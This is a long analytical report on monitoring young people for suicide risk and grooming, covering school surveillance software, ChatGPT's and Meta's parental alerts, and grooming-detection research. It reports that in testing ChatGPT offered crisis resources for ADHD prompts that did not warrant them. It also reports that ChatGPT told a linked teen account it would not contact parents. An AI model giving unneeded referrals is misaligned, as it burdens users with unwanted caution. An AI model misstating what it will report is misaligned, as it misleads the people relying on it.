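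An examination that finds no danger can still have been a reasonable precaution, as with a medical test that comes back negative. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and unhelpful, though he gave no figure. If he is right, an examination can also harm a student who was correctly flagged as suicidal. To judge the programme, one would need to know how many of the 72 the hospitals kept, how many of the students behind the 500 alerts later attempted suicide, and how many would have accepted help voluntarily.

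### What an alert reveals about a student

Alerts can also reveal private information to adults that has nothing to do with danger. When Vancouver's school district accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, the reporters found that the software had potentially outed at least six students to school officials. The students had written about being gay or transgender, or about struggling with gender dysphoria, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate reported that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to their family. Another student there described losing trust in teachers. The school board ended its Gaggle pilot because it did not think the software was worth the risk to students' relationships with adults.

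The alert in Durham may have been correct. The harm came from who saw it and what else it revealed, so eliminating false alarms would not have prevented it.

The Vancouver documents also included students' accounts of suicide attempts, and anyone with the link could read them without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It leaves the links open until then so that a school's emergency contacts can read an alert quickly on their phones at night.

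### How often police become involved

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns for digital rights, surveys teachers and students about school technology every year. The figures below are for schools that monitor students online. The teachers' answers come from *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025). The students' answers come from *Hidden Harms* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022) for the first year and Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) for the other two.

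| Answer | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers: police contacted a student because of monitoring | 44% | 38% | 24% |
| Students: police contacted them or another student | – | 26% | 20% |
| Students: monitoring outed them or another student | 13% | 19% | 12% |

These percentages count respondents who know of police contact with anyone at their school, so they can be much higher than the share of students contacted. If police question one student in a school of 1,000 and a fifth of the others hear about it, 20% will answer yes. The trend is more informative than the level. The teachers' figure nearly halved in two years, and in the second of those years the share who said that police receive after-hours alerts fell from 32% to 23%. The next survey, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand*, found that these harms were still common in 2024–25 but had not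 increased.

Punishment seems to be a more common result than help. In the 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had flagged students for discipline, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or another qualified adult. School officials usually defend the software by pointing to suicides, but 70% of these teachers said the monitoring was for finding violations of discipline policy, and 47% said it was for finding students in a mental health crisis.

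### Unequal effects

Some groups report more of these consequences than others. In the next table, the race figures come from THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022), and the special education figures come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Off Task* (2023). The rest come from the 2022 and 2024 surveys. A disability plan is a school's formal plan to support or accommodate a disabled student.

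| What happened to the respondent or another student | Survey | Group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble over a flag | 2022 | Hispanic 55%, Black 48% | White 41% |
| Got in trouble for something online | 2024 | LGBTQ+ 55% | Other students 41% |
| Police or another adult made contact over a possible crime | 2022 | LGBTQ+ 31% | Other students 19% |
| Monitoring outed a student | 2024 | LGBTQ+ 18% | Other students 10% |
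| Monitoring outed a student | 2024 | Disability plan 17% | No plan 9% |
| Got in trouble for their reaction when confronted | 2024 | Disability plan 33% | No plan 27% |
| Police contacted a student (teachers' answers) | 2023 | Special education teachers 46% | Other teachers 30% |

The surveys don't show why these gaps exist. One likely cause is that schools monitor some students more than others. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that schools watch students more heavily if a school device is the only one they have. The student in the earlier example who sent 100 messages a week had nearly a 10% chance of a false flag that week, and a student who sends 200 has an 18% chance. If students without their own laptops send twice as many monitored messages, a classifier would wrongly flag them almost twice as often even if it treated every message identically. O'Daffer and colleagues also suggest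 that the algorithms may be biased, and staff may react more harshly to some students than to others. The survey questions also cover other students, so part of each gap may reflect whom the respondents know.

Part of the difference for LGBTQ+ students may be help that they needed. In 2022, 46% of them said that a counsellor or other adult had contacted them or another student about mental health concerns, compared with 30% of other students. LGBTQ+ teenagers report suicidal thoughts more often than their classmates, so a system that worked perfectly would flag a larger share of them. This greater need for help does not explain the gaps in outing or discipline.

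### Students who are never flagged

In the 2022 survey, about half of students said they weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew the school was monitoring them. More than six in ten students with a learning difference or physical disability said the same. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a US think tank, warned that students might hesitate to search for help on a school device for fear of a flag. Students have some reason to be careful. In *Merrill v. Marana*, a case discussed in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026), a school district punished a student over an email draft written off campus.

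The Center for Democracy & Technology found in 2022 that only 55% of LGBTQ+ students, who may most need someone to talk to, were comfortable with a school counsellor seeing their monitoring data, compared with 71% of other students.

These surveys recorded students' discomfort, but none measured whether students stopped asking for help. That would be hard to measure now, because 89% of teachers in the latest survey said their school monitors students, which leaves few unmonitored schools to compare. Monitoring might even encourage some students to seek help by writing things they hope an adult will see. Defenders also argue that a school computer is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, which is a fair point unless the school device is the only computer in the student's home.

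Even if monitoring discourages only a small share of students from talking about suicidal thoughts, the effect could matter because every student is monitored. In a district of 10,000 high-school students, about 1,400 would seriously consider suicide in a year, based on CDC figures. If monitoring led 5% of them to keep quiet, 70 suicidal students would be harder to reach, and none of them would appear in the alert records.

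### The children counsellors reached

The first argument for monitoring is that it finds students whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. WGBH's *Software flags suicidal students presenting privacy dilemma* (2016) describes a school employee, Yeh, who saw a worrying search history in GoGuardian and told the principals and a guidance counsellor. The counsellor talked to the student, and Yeh said the conversation led to positive interventions. This had happened three times in three years at the school, which had not expected to use the software that way. In Neosho, Missouri, the official in charge of the district's laptops said it happened there about once a semester.

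These accounts deserve serious consideration. A teenager who searches at midnight for ways to die may not have told anyone, and some students in Vancouver did write about suicide attempts where Gaggle could see them. Screening with a questionnaire requires a nurse to be present and the patient to answer honestly, and 13% of the suicidal patients at Johns Hopkins screened negative. Software picks up what students write when nobody has asked them anything. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems told Lurye that it helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive". If schools respond to alerts with a quiet conversation, saving one child's life justifies dozens of mistaken conversations. On this view, the arrests and night visits are a reason for schools to change how they respond to alerts while continuing to monitor students.

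That reasoning is sound, but the accounts can't show how often it applies, because counsellors can't see what would have happened without an alert.

### Lower suicide rates in counties with Beacon

GoGuardian's evidence is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compares 65 US counties with sustained use of Beacon, the company's suicide alert software, to 1,236 control counties. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the Beacon counties with the change in the control counties, so that nationwide trends cancel out. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties than in the control counties, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for demographics and region.

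According to the study, "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian (2025) repeats this caveat in its announcement but adds that the findings "strongly suggest" such tools may play a meaningful role in prevention. A footnote to the announcement begins "We analyzed", so the company appears to have done the study or taken part in it. Because it sells the product, it would be useful for someone else to repeat the analysis.

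The method works only if the two groups of counties would have changed in the same way without Beacon, and the pandemic makes that doubtful. Hansen, Sabia and Schaller found in *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* that returning from online to in-person school was associated with 12% to 18% more teen suicides. Counties reopened their schools at different times during the 2020–21 school year. Schools in the Beacon counties were presumably well supplied with laptops, and if they stayed online longer, suicide rates there would have been lower in early 2021 even without the software. This could explain part of the 26% gap but probably not all of it, since the reopening effect is smaller than that and most schools were open again by autumn 2021.

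Selection is another problem. The group of counties with sustained use leaves out places that tried Beacon and stopped using it, and districts that keep paying for it may also have more money, more counsellors or other prevention programmes. Adjusting for demographics and region would not remove these differences.

The effect is also implausibly large. A county's suicide rate includes young people whose schools don't use Beacon, and those who showed no sign of risk on a school device. If half of a county's young people attended schools with Beacon, suicides among them would have to fall by about 53% to lower the county's rate by 26.4%. REACH VET, in which clinicians contacted the patients the algorithm flagged, produced no detectable fall in deaths. Beacon may have prevented some suicides in these counties, but most of the 26.4% fall probably has another cause.

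### Counting lives saved

GoGuardian says in a case study that Beacon saved student lives in Neosho, where it says the suicide rate had been nearly 30 times the national average. Thirty times the national rate for ages 15 to 19 is about 280 deaths per 100,000, or about four deaths in a single year in a district with 1,500 teenagers. A rate that extreme in a small place nearly always falls afterwards, whether or not the district buys a product like Beacon. REACH VET's evaluators had to subtract the same kind of improvement, because the algorithm flagged patients when they were doing worst.

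Nobody can check a count of lives saved, because each one is a death that didn't happen. A company can count alerts about students who seemed to be planning suicide, but it has to assume how many of those students would have died without the alert. CDC's survey and national death figures imply that about one in 640 high-school students who attempt suicide in a year dies by suicide. Counting every interrupted attempt as a life saved would therefore overstate the total several hundredfold.

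National death rates at least set a rough ceiling on how many lives monitoring could save. Gaggle monitors about 6 million students, and at the national rate for ages 10 to 19, about 380 of them would die by suicide in a year. If a company of that size reported saving a thousand lives in a year, it would be implying that its students would otherwise have died at more than three times the national rate. Ellen Yan, then the director of Beacon, was more candid, telling Connecticut Public (2021) that there was "honestly not a lot of data" on suicide prevention nationally.

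### What a controlled trial would measure

A trial would assign schools at random to start monitoring now or a year later, and compare the two groups during that year. A randomised study has already tested a suicide prevention programme for high-school students, *Signs of Suicide*, and found that it reduced suicidal behaviour. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* calls it the only universal programme that had done so at the time.

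Suicides are too rare to be a study's main outcome. Detecting a 26% fall from the national rate for ages 15 to 19 would take more than 2 million students in each group, followed for a year. About 6% of high-school students report a suicide attempt each year, so detecting the same fall in attempts would take about 3,200 students in each group, or several times that after accounting for similarities among students in the same school. GoGuardian offers districts a free 90-day trial of Beacon so that they can evaluate its impact. In a district with 10,000 teenagers, about four in five such trials would pass without a suicide even if Beacon had no effect.

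The researchers would have to measure suicide attempts through anonymous surveys and hospital records in both groups, because the control schools would have no alerts to count. They would also need to ask whether students had talked to a counsellor or searched for help, to learn whether monitoring discourages them from doing so. To measure harms, they would record police contacts, involuntary examinations, punishments and cases of students being outed, separately for each group of students. They would also record the hours that staff spent on alerts.

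A third group of schools could spend the same money on counsellors. Vancouver's contract cost about as much as one extra counsellor, so a district choosing between the two needs to know which reaches more students in trouble.

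## ChatGPT's alerts to parents

School monitoring software covers only what students write on school devices or in school accounts, but teenagers also confide in chatbots on their own phones. Since September 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has alerted some parents when their teenager's conversations suggest self-harm. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, cites a survey in which 40% of children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT.

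A parent may get only one or two alerts while their child is growing up, which is too few to learn how often the alerts are right. The parent also usually has to decide alone what to do.

### From a conversation to a notification

A parent can receive alerts only after linking accounts with their teenager. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), automated systems look for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what the systems detect. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company said it was also working out when to call emergency services, for example if a life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

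The steps are much the same today. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that alerts are not real-time monitoring and may not catch every concern. OpenAI says it aims to send alerts within an hour. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

The alert gives a brief description of the type of concern and some advice, but no part of the conversation. This protects teenagers' privacy better than the school alerts did, but a parent can't tell whether a poem or an actual plan triggered the alert. The alerts that Common Sense Media's testers received didn't give the time of the conversation either. A parent can check an alert only by asking the teenager, who may deny it. GoGuardian lets schools report whether an alert was accurate, while OpenAI's help page only directs parents with questions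 to customer support.

### More reasons for an alert

OpenAI extended the alerts several times in 2026. In July it began telling parents when it had closed a linked teenager's account over violent threats or acts (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). According to an update on the Chinese edition of the original announcement, OpenAI's *家長控制簡介* (2025), these alerts should not cover fiction, gaming, discussion of news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. Several of these categories, especially fiction, caused false alarms in schools.

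In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. The company promised alerts about eating disorders in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and those alerts went live on 10 September.

The latest addition to the alerts covers chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI may notify parents of either if their account is linked to their teenager's, though it is still rolling this out.

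The violence alerts are more likely to be false than the earlier ones. OpenAI presumably closes accounts permanently only rarely and with some care, but ending a single chat is a much smaller step, so it will probably happen more often and on weaker evidence. OpenAI promises that a trained reviewer will look at every concern about self-harm or disordered eating before an alert goes out, but says only that violence alerts "may follow a different review process".

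In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature for adults called Trusted Contact. The user chooses one other adult, who has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the same combination of automated detection, human review and a short notification without a transcript. But ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. If the system has misread a joke, the user can warn the contact before the notification arrives.

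Teenagers may not get such a warning. In one Common Sense Media test on a linked account, ChatGPT said it would not contact the user's parents. A teenager who believes that may write more openly and feel more betrayed when a parent brings up an alert.

### The arithmetic for a million users

OpenAI accepted from the start that some alerts would be wrong. It wrote in 2025 that it would rather alert a parent when there was no real danger than stay silent when there was. As with suicide screening, whether this is better depends on how many false alarms there are and how parents respond to them.

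OpenAI has published enough to estimate the base rate very roughly. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A footnote compares detecting such rare conversations to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

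Of a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. The table assumes that the system detects 90% of them and that each user counts once a week. The last column gives the chance that a user who is never suicidal gets at least one false flag in a year, assuming that errors occur at random.

| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | PPV | False flag within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 41% |
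| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% | 0.5% |

The 90% sensitivity used in every row is optimistic. The school software had a sensitivity of 43% at the same specificity as the middle row. With that sensitivity, the middle row's PPV would be 39%, and the system would miss 855 of the 1,500.

Counting messages gives a lower PPV. Of a million messages, 500 would contain signs of suicidal thinking. A system with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 450 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones, so its PPV would be 31%.

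These are flags, which reviewers check before OpenAI sends an alert. If the reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags and dismissed 90% of the false ones, PPV in the top row would rise from 12% to 55%. For every million linked teenagers, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 67 flags an hour. At ten minutes a flag, 11 reviewers would have to be working at any given moment, compared with two or three at a 0.1% rate. Since OpenAI describes the team as small, the company probably either has set a strict threshold or has few linked teenagers.

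### How far to trust the 0.15%

The estimate covers users of all ages, and the rate among teenagers with linked accounts could be quite different. Worried parents are probably more likely to set up the link, but a teenager who wants to hide something can refuse it or remove it later. If the rate among linked teenagers were 0.3%, PPV would be 21% at a 1% false positive rate and 73% at 0.1%.

The figure also comes from OpenAI's own detection tools, so it contains their mistakes. Suppose those tools have 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and OpenAI simply counted the users they flagged. Two-thirds of the flagged users would then be false positives, and the true share would be about 0.06%. PPV in the middle row of the table would drop from 57% to 33%. If the tools instead made no false flags but missed half the cases, the true share would be 0.3%. OpenAI may have corrected for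 such errors, but it doesn't explain how it made the estimate. It says that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

Even a perfect count would miss people who are planning suicide but never mention it to ChatGPT. The rate of danger could therefore be higher than the low rate of explicit signs in conversations suggests.

In the same post, OpenAI also reports that its new model scored 91% in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. That score is the share of ChatGPT's replies that met the company's standards. It does not measure the detector's accuracy, how many parents get an alert or how many alerts are right.

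### Common Sense Media's test

Outsiders can test the alerts by pretending to be teenagers in trouble. Common Sense Media did so between July and September 2026 and published the results on 7 October. Its testers opened more than a dozen free accounts in the names of teenagers, with no earlier conversations, and linked each to a parent's account. They did not change any settings.

The testers then played four characters. Amara, 14, asks for a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, has a history of self-harm and asks how to cut more deeply. Vivian, 17, has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and wants support for cutting calories. Elise, 16, has been purging for a year. Each conversation had a fixed length, from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

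Alerts did arrive for two other accounts, where testers were working through a long list of mental health prompts. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

| | New accounts | Long test before August launch | Long test after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Subscription | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Prompts | Not given | 990 | 450 |
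| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Not given | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| When alerts arrived | – | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message | Within an hour of testing the topic |

Three of the four alerts were about suicide or self-harm, and one was about disordered eating.

OpenAI rejected the findings about new accounts. It told the Associated Press that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. The representative said this delay happens once, and that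 OpenAI has committed to sending later alerts within an hour.

After hearing this, Common Sense Media checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI mentioned and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions. Fowler, who works with the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, says in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that the testers saw failures well beyond the delay. The group has not said how many accounts were in each category, though that number would largely settle the argument.

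The delay matters to parents even if it explains most of the missing alerts. OpenAI updated its help page to mention the delay only after the test. A mother who links the accounts the evening she finds a worrying note in her daughter's room could go without alerts during the hours when she most expects them.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. It says in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that it keeps complete editorial independence. Its harsh assessment of a funder's product is some evidence of that, but the group also campaigns on children's technology and had its own reasons to publicise failures.

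### What a test of true cases can measure

Every account in the test belonged to a fictional teenager in crisis, so the test could show how often the system misses such teenagers but not how often it sends false alerts. A system that alerted parents about every conversation would have received a perfect score.

The long tests included harmless prompts. Of the 990 prompts before the launch, 449 did not warrant a crisis resource, but they came from the same account as the other 541, so any alert to that parent would have been correct whichever prompt set it off. To measure false alerts, testers would need many accounts with ordinary homework, gossip and song lyrics. If 3,000 such accounts ran for a week without an alert, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the usual rule of thumb. An outside group would struggle to run a test that size with realistic conversations. Outsiders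 can look for missed alerts, but in practice only OpenAI, which has the real conversations, can count the false ones or ask parents about them.

The test did find false positives in ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists had judged that none of them warranted one. Over the same period, it offered no crisis resource in 26% of the cases where the psychiatrists thought one necessary. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them before one matters, which would be alert fatigue in the person the warning is about. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that, in its larger-scale data, hotline information appeared more often for under-18s during the test period. That increase doesn't settle the matter, because it could also come from ChatGPT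 giving more hotline numbers to teenagers who did not need them.

All 450 prompts in the long tests came from one imaginary child with one parent, so the two alerts emphasised in press coverage don't imply a detection rate of less than 1%. A system that sends an alert and then pauses further alerts about the same child for a while would produce this pattern. The 251 serious prompts also did not all call for an alert to a parent. The psychiatrists were judging whether ChatGPT should mention a crisis resource, and the conditions covered included psychosis and substance use, for which OpenAI has not promised parents any alert.

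Counting by child, parents eventually got an alert for both long-running accounts but for none of the new ones. If the system detected one in five conversations like those on the new accounts, it would miss thirteen in a row about 5% of the time. The result therefore suggests a sensitivity below roughly 20% for a first conversation, provided that alerts were active on every account. If they were active on only six, a sensitivity of 40% would still be plausible. All the conversations came from four scripts, so the accounts were not fully independent and the uncertainty is wider than these figures suggest.

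Whether a missing alert was a failure also depends on how the parent would have responded. Amara's father is abusive, and one tester's message warned that contacting him could get the child killed. Common Sense Media counts that case as a missed alert. OpenAI sends alerts to whichever adult has linked the account and includes no transcript to show the reviewers' reasons. A correct alert could therefore put a child like Amara in more danger.

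### Do alerts depend on an account's history?

Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has accumulated, not on how serious a teenager's statements are. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework for months and then disclosed a crisis for the first time would have little protection.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses when a later conversation raises a serious concern. The company presents them as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies and doesn't mention alerts to parents. If the alert system uses something similar, earlier conversations would affect its alerts.

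However, the test is weak evidence for that because the two sets of accounts differed in several ways. The new accounts were free and the long-running ones were paid. All the long-running accounts had been linked long enough to be active by the end of their tests, but some new accounts had not. Two of the four characters had eating disorders, and OpenAI didn't switch on alerts for those until 10 September, so any earlier conversations they had could not have led to an alert. The switch-on date can't explain every case, because at least one test on a 16-year-old's free account took place on 17 September.

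The number of prompts could also explain the difference. The two long tests produced four alerts from 792 serious prompts, or one per 198. If each serious prompt had that same chance of triggering an alert, regardless of the account's history, sending 20 on each of 12 new accounts would have a 30% chance of producing no alerts. With 50 on each, the chance would be about 5%.

The dates of the alerts fit the theory poorly. The post-launch tests began on 25 August, and a screenshot shows that a test on 28 August triggered the suicide alert. Unless the testers had used that account earlier, it had three days of history, not weeks. The eating-disorder alert came from a test on 11 September, the day after OpenAI released that type of alert, so the release date explains its timing at least as well as the account's history does. In the earlier round, one alert arrived only three hours after the first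 crisis-level message.

A better test would vary only the accounts' conversation history. Testers would open accounts on the same plan, link them all at least a day in advance, and have the same conversation on each. Some accounts would have no earlier conversations, some would have weeks of homework help, and others weeks of conversations showing distress. Common Sense Media did not test the homework group, which matters most to parents because most teenagers who use ChatGPT resemble it.

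The group also compares ChatGPT with AI mental health apps built for teenagers. In its tests of those apps, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. The group concedes that some difference is reasonable because ChatGPT is a larger, global product. The base rate is another reason for the difference. Teenagers go to a mental health app because they are struggling, so more of its users are likely to be at risk. If 15% were at risk in a given week, 94% of the alerts from the detector that gave ChatGPT a PPV of 12% would be correct. Such an app can reasonably phone a parent at the first sign of trouble, but ChatGPT would need a far more accurate detector to do the same.

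### Meta's alerts

In 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, began sending two kinds of alert, both only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The first, which Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced in February, tells parents when their teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Meta also blocks the search results and shows the teenager helplines instead.

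OpenAI is unusually direct about alert fatigue. It says it wants to avoid unnecessary notifications because too many "could make the notifications less useful overall", so it alerts parents only after "a few searches" within a short period, though it doesn't give the number. It says it is still erring on the side of caution and will notify some parents when there is no real cause for concern.

Requiring several searches should prevent many false alarms from teenagers who look up a word once out of curiosity. It won't prevent those from students researching suicide for a class, because the word "suicide" alone counts as a search term. It also means that a teenager who searches only once won't trigger an alert, even if the search is serious.

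In July Meta added alerts about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Meta (2026) says it built a separate AI system to find conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even if the reference is subtle. Staff review every flagged conversation before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, they alert the parent.

OpenAI's wording suggests a stricter rule, since its reviewers look for a "serious" concern. This difference in rules could matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose both companies had the detector in the top row of the earlier table, with 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones. The table below compares a strict reviewer, who confirms 80% of the true flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones, with a cautious reviewer, who confirms 98% and dismisses 50%. All four percentages are hypothetical.

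| Reviewer | True alerts | False alerts | PPV | Missed, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,080 | 499 | 68% | 420 |
| Cautious | 1,323 | 4,993 | 21% | 177 |

The cautious reviewer reaches 243 more teenagers in trouble and sends about 4,500 more false alerts, or 18 for each additional teenager. Parents might well accept that trade-off if a false alert leads to an awkward talk. It would be much harder to accept if many parents took away the phone or, in a home like Amara's, became violent. Meta worries about sending too many search alerts, yet tells its reviewers to send the doubtful chat alerts. The two policies can be consistent, because a conversation contains more information than a search term, but that depends on how many chat alerts parents get.

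Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about Meta AI users who may be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. It doesn't say how many of the people referred were in danger when help arrived.

### The unpublished figures

When OpenAI launched its teen version, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parents could not find out how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive or how often the system fails to send one. In October Common Sense Media wrote that OpenAI had still published no safety data on individual features. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that month, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). The company's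 announcements and help pages about the alerts give no alert counts or error rates.

Meta's two announcements have the same gaps as OpenAI's. Neither company says how many teenagers its alerts cover, how many conversations its software flags, what share of those flags reviewers dismiss, or how many alerts parents receive. These numbers would show how common alerts are and how many flags human review removes, but not what share of alerts are correct. To measure that, the companies would have to ask parents what they found when they talked to their child, and allow for teenagers who denied a real problem. Neither has said that it does this, although Meta says it will keep listening to feedback to see whether its threshold is right.

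Sensitivity would be harder to establish. The companies would need to learn which teenagers without an alert later harmed themselves, and then review those teenagers' conversations. Unlike a hospital, a chatbot company usually hears about a missed case only if the family finds the conversations and comes forward.

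## Detecting grooming in online chats

To detect grooming, software has to judge a conversation between two people, one of whom is trying to seem harmless, whereas ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on what a teenager writes about themselves. The software's flags usually go to the platform's moderators or investigators, and a false alarm can make an innocent adult look like a child abuser.

### Ordinary messages over weeks or months

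Grooming chats often start with personal details and friendly talk, according to *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021). Later the adult turns the conversation to sex, tries to isolate the child from other people and arranges a meeting. The early messages look like those of any two new friends, and many of the later ones resemble flirting between teenagers or consenting adults. The adult's age and intentions make the chat abusive, but the text may not reveal either. Ages on user profiles are unreliable because predators commonly give false ones.

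The complete grooming chats that Vogt and colleagues collected average about 2,100 messages. A classifier that scores one message at a time will rate most of them harmless, and one that flags a chat only once the evidence is clear may do so after the abuse has happened.

Researchers also have very few real grooming chats to learn from. These chats are evidence in criminal cases, and in many countries, including Germany, it is illegal even to obtain logs of sexual chats involving children. Nearly all published research therefore uses chats from the Perverted Justice Foundation, whose adult volunteers posed as children in public chat rooms until 2019 to help the authorities convict predators.

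### The PAN 2012 competition

Much of the research uses data from a 2012 competition run by PAN, which organises shared tasks in text analysis. Contestants received chat logs and had to identify the predators among the users and the lines that best showed the predatory behaviour. The predators' chats came from Perverted Justice. The others, which included cybersex between consenting adults, came from public chat channels and from Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random.

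*Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms* (Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues, 2012) describes the training data that all the teams received. It had 97,671 users, of whom 142 (0.15%) were predators, and 66,914 conversations, of which 2,015 (3%) involved a predator.

Sixteen teams entered the main task. PAN ranked them by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. The winners, a Mexican team led by Esaú Villatoro-Tello, scored 0.935, and the lowest score was 0.006, according to PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012). Finding the lines that revealed grooming was much harder. The best score on that task was 0.476, on a measure that favours recall, and Villatoro-Tello's team scored 0.0002. A moderator given only a user's name has to search the whole chat for the relevant lines.

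Peersman and colleagues' entry shows why systems need to combine evidence from many messages. Their classifier for single posts found 11,153 of the 15,702 predator posts in their validation data, but it also flagged 53,563 posts by other people, so its PPV was 17%. They then tried several ways of classifying users instead of posts. The table compares the results for 60 predators and roughly 32,000 other users.

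| Method | Predators found | Others wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each user's ten most suspicious posts | 56 | 93 | 38% |
| All of a user's posts read together | 49 | 7 | 88% |
| Both methods combined | 51 | 10 | 84% |
| Combined, with at most one predator per chat | 51 | 3 | 94% |

The last step helped because the software had sometimes flagged both people in a chat. Peersman and colleagues suspect that the supposed victims had picked up some of the predator's vocabulary. On a real platform, this error would put a groomed child under suspicion.

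### What the competition scores hide

A system can score well while missing many predators. On the competition's test data, 152 of the 170 users on Peersman and colleagues' final list were predators, a PPV of 89%. But sensitivity was only 60%, compared with 85% on their own validation data. The entry still came sixth, with an F0.5 score of 0.81, because F0.5 gives less weight to missed predators than to false alarms.

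The scores also depend on the base rate. Three wrong flags among 32,000 users is a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Even then, PPV would fall from 94% to about 48% if one user in 10,000 were a predator, and to about 8% if one in 100,000 were. Three errors are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, so the true PPVs could be considerably higher or lower.

The data differ from real chats in ways that probably make the task easier. Vogt and colleagues cite linguists who found that the Perverted Justice chats lack the forceful persuasion and extortion that occur in real grooming. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) adds that the volunteers often tried to get offenders to be explicit and to arrange a meeting, which children don't do. Every grooming chat also came from one website and every other chat from elsewhere,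 so a classifier could score well partly by learning that website's style.

The harmless chats are unrepresentative too. Most are between strangers, and almost none are between close friends, relatives or couples, whose affectionate messages would likely cause false flags. The data contain no emojis and are more than a decade old.

Finally, the competition tested whether software could recognise grooming after it had happened. The organisers cut each chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes, kept only pieces of up to 150 messages, and left out the order of the pieces. The data therefore cannot show how early in a chat a system would have raised the alarm.

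### Deciding before the chat ends

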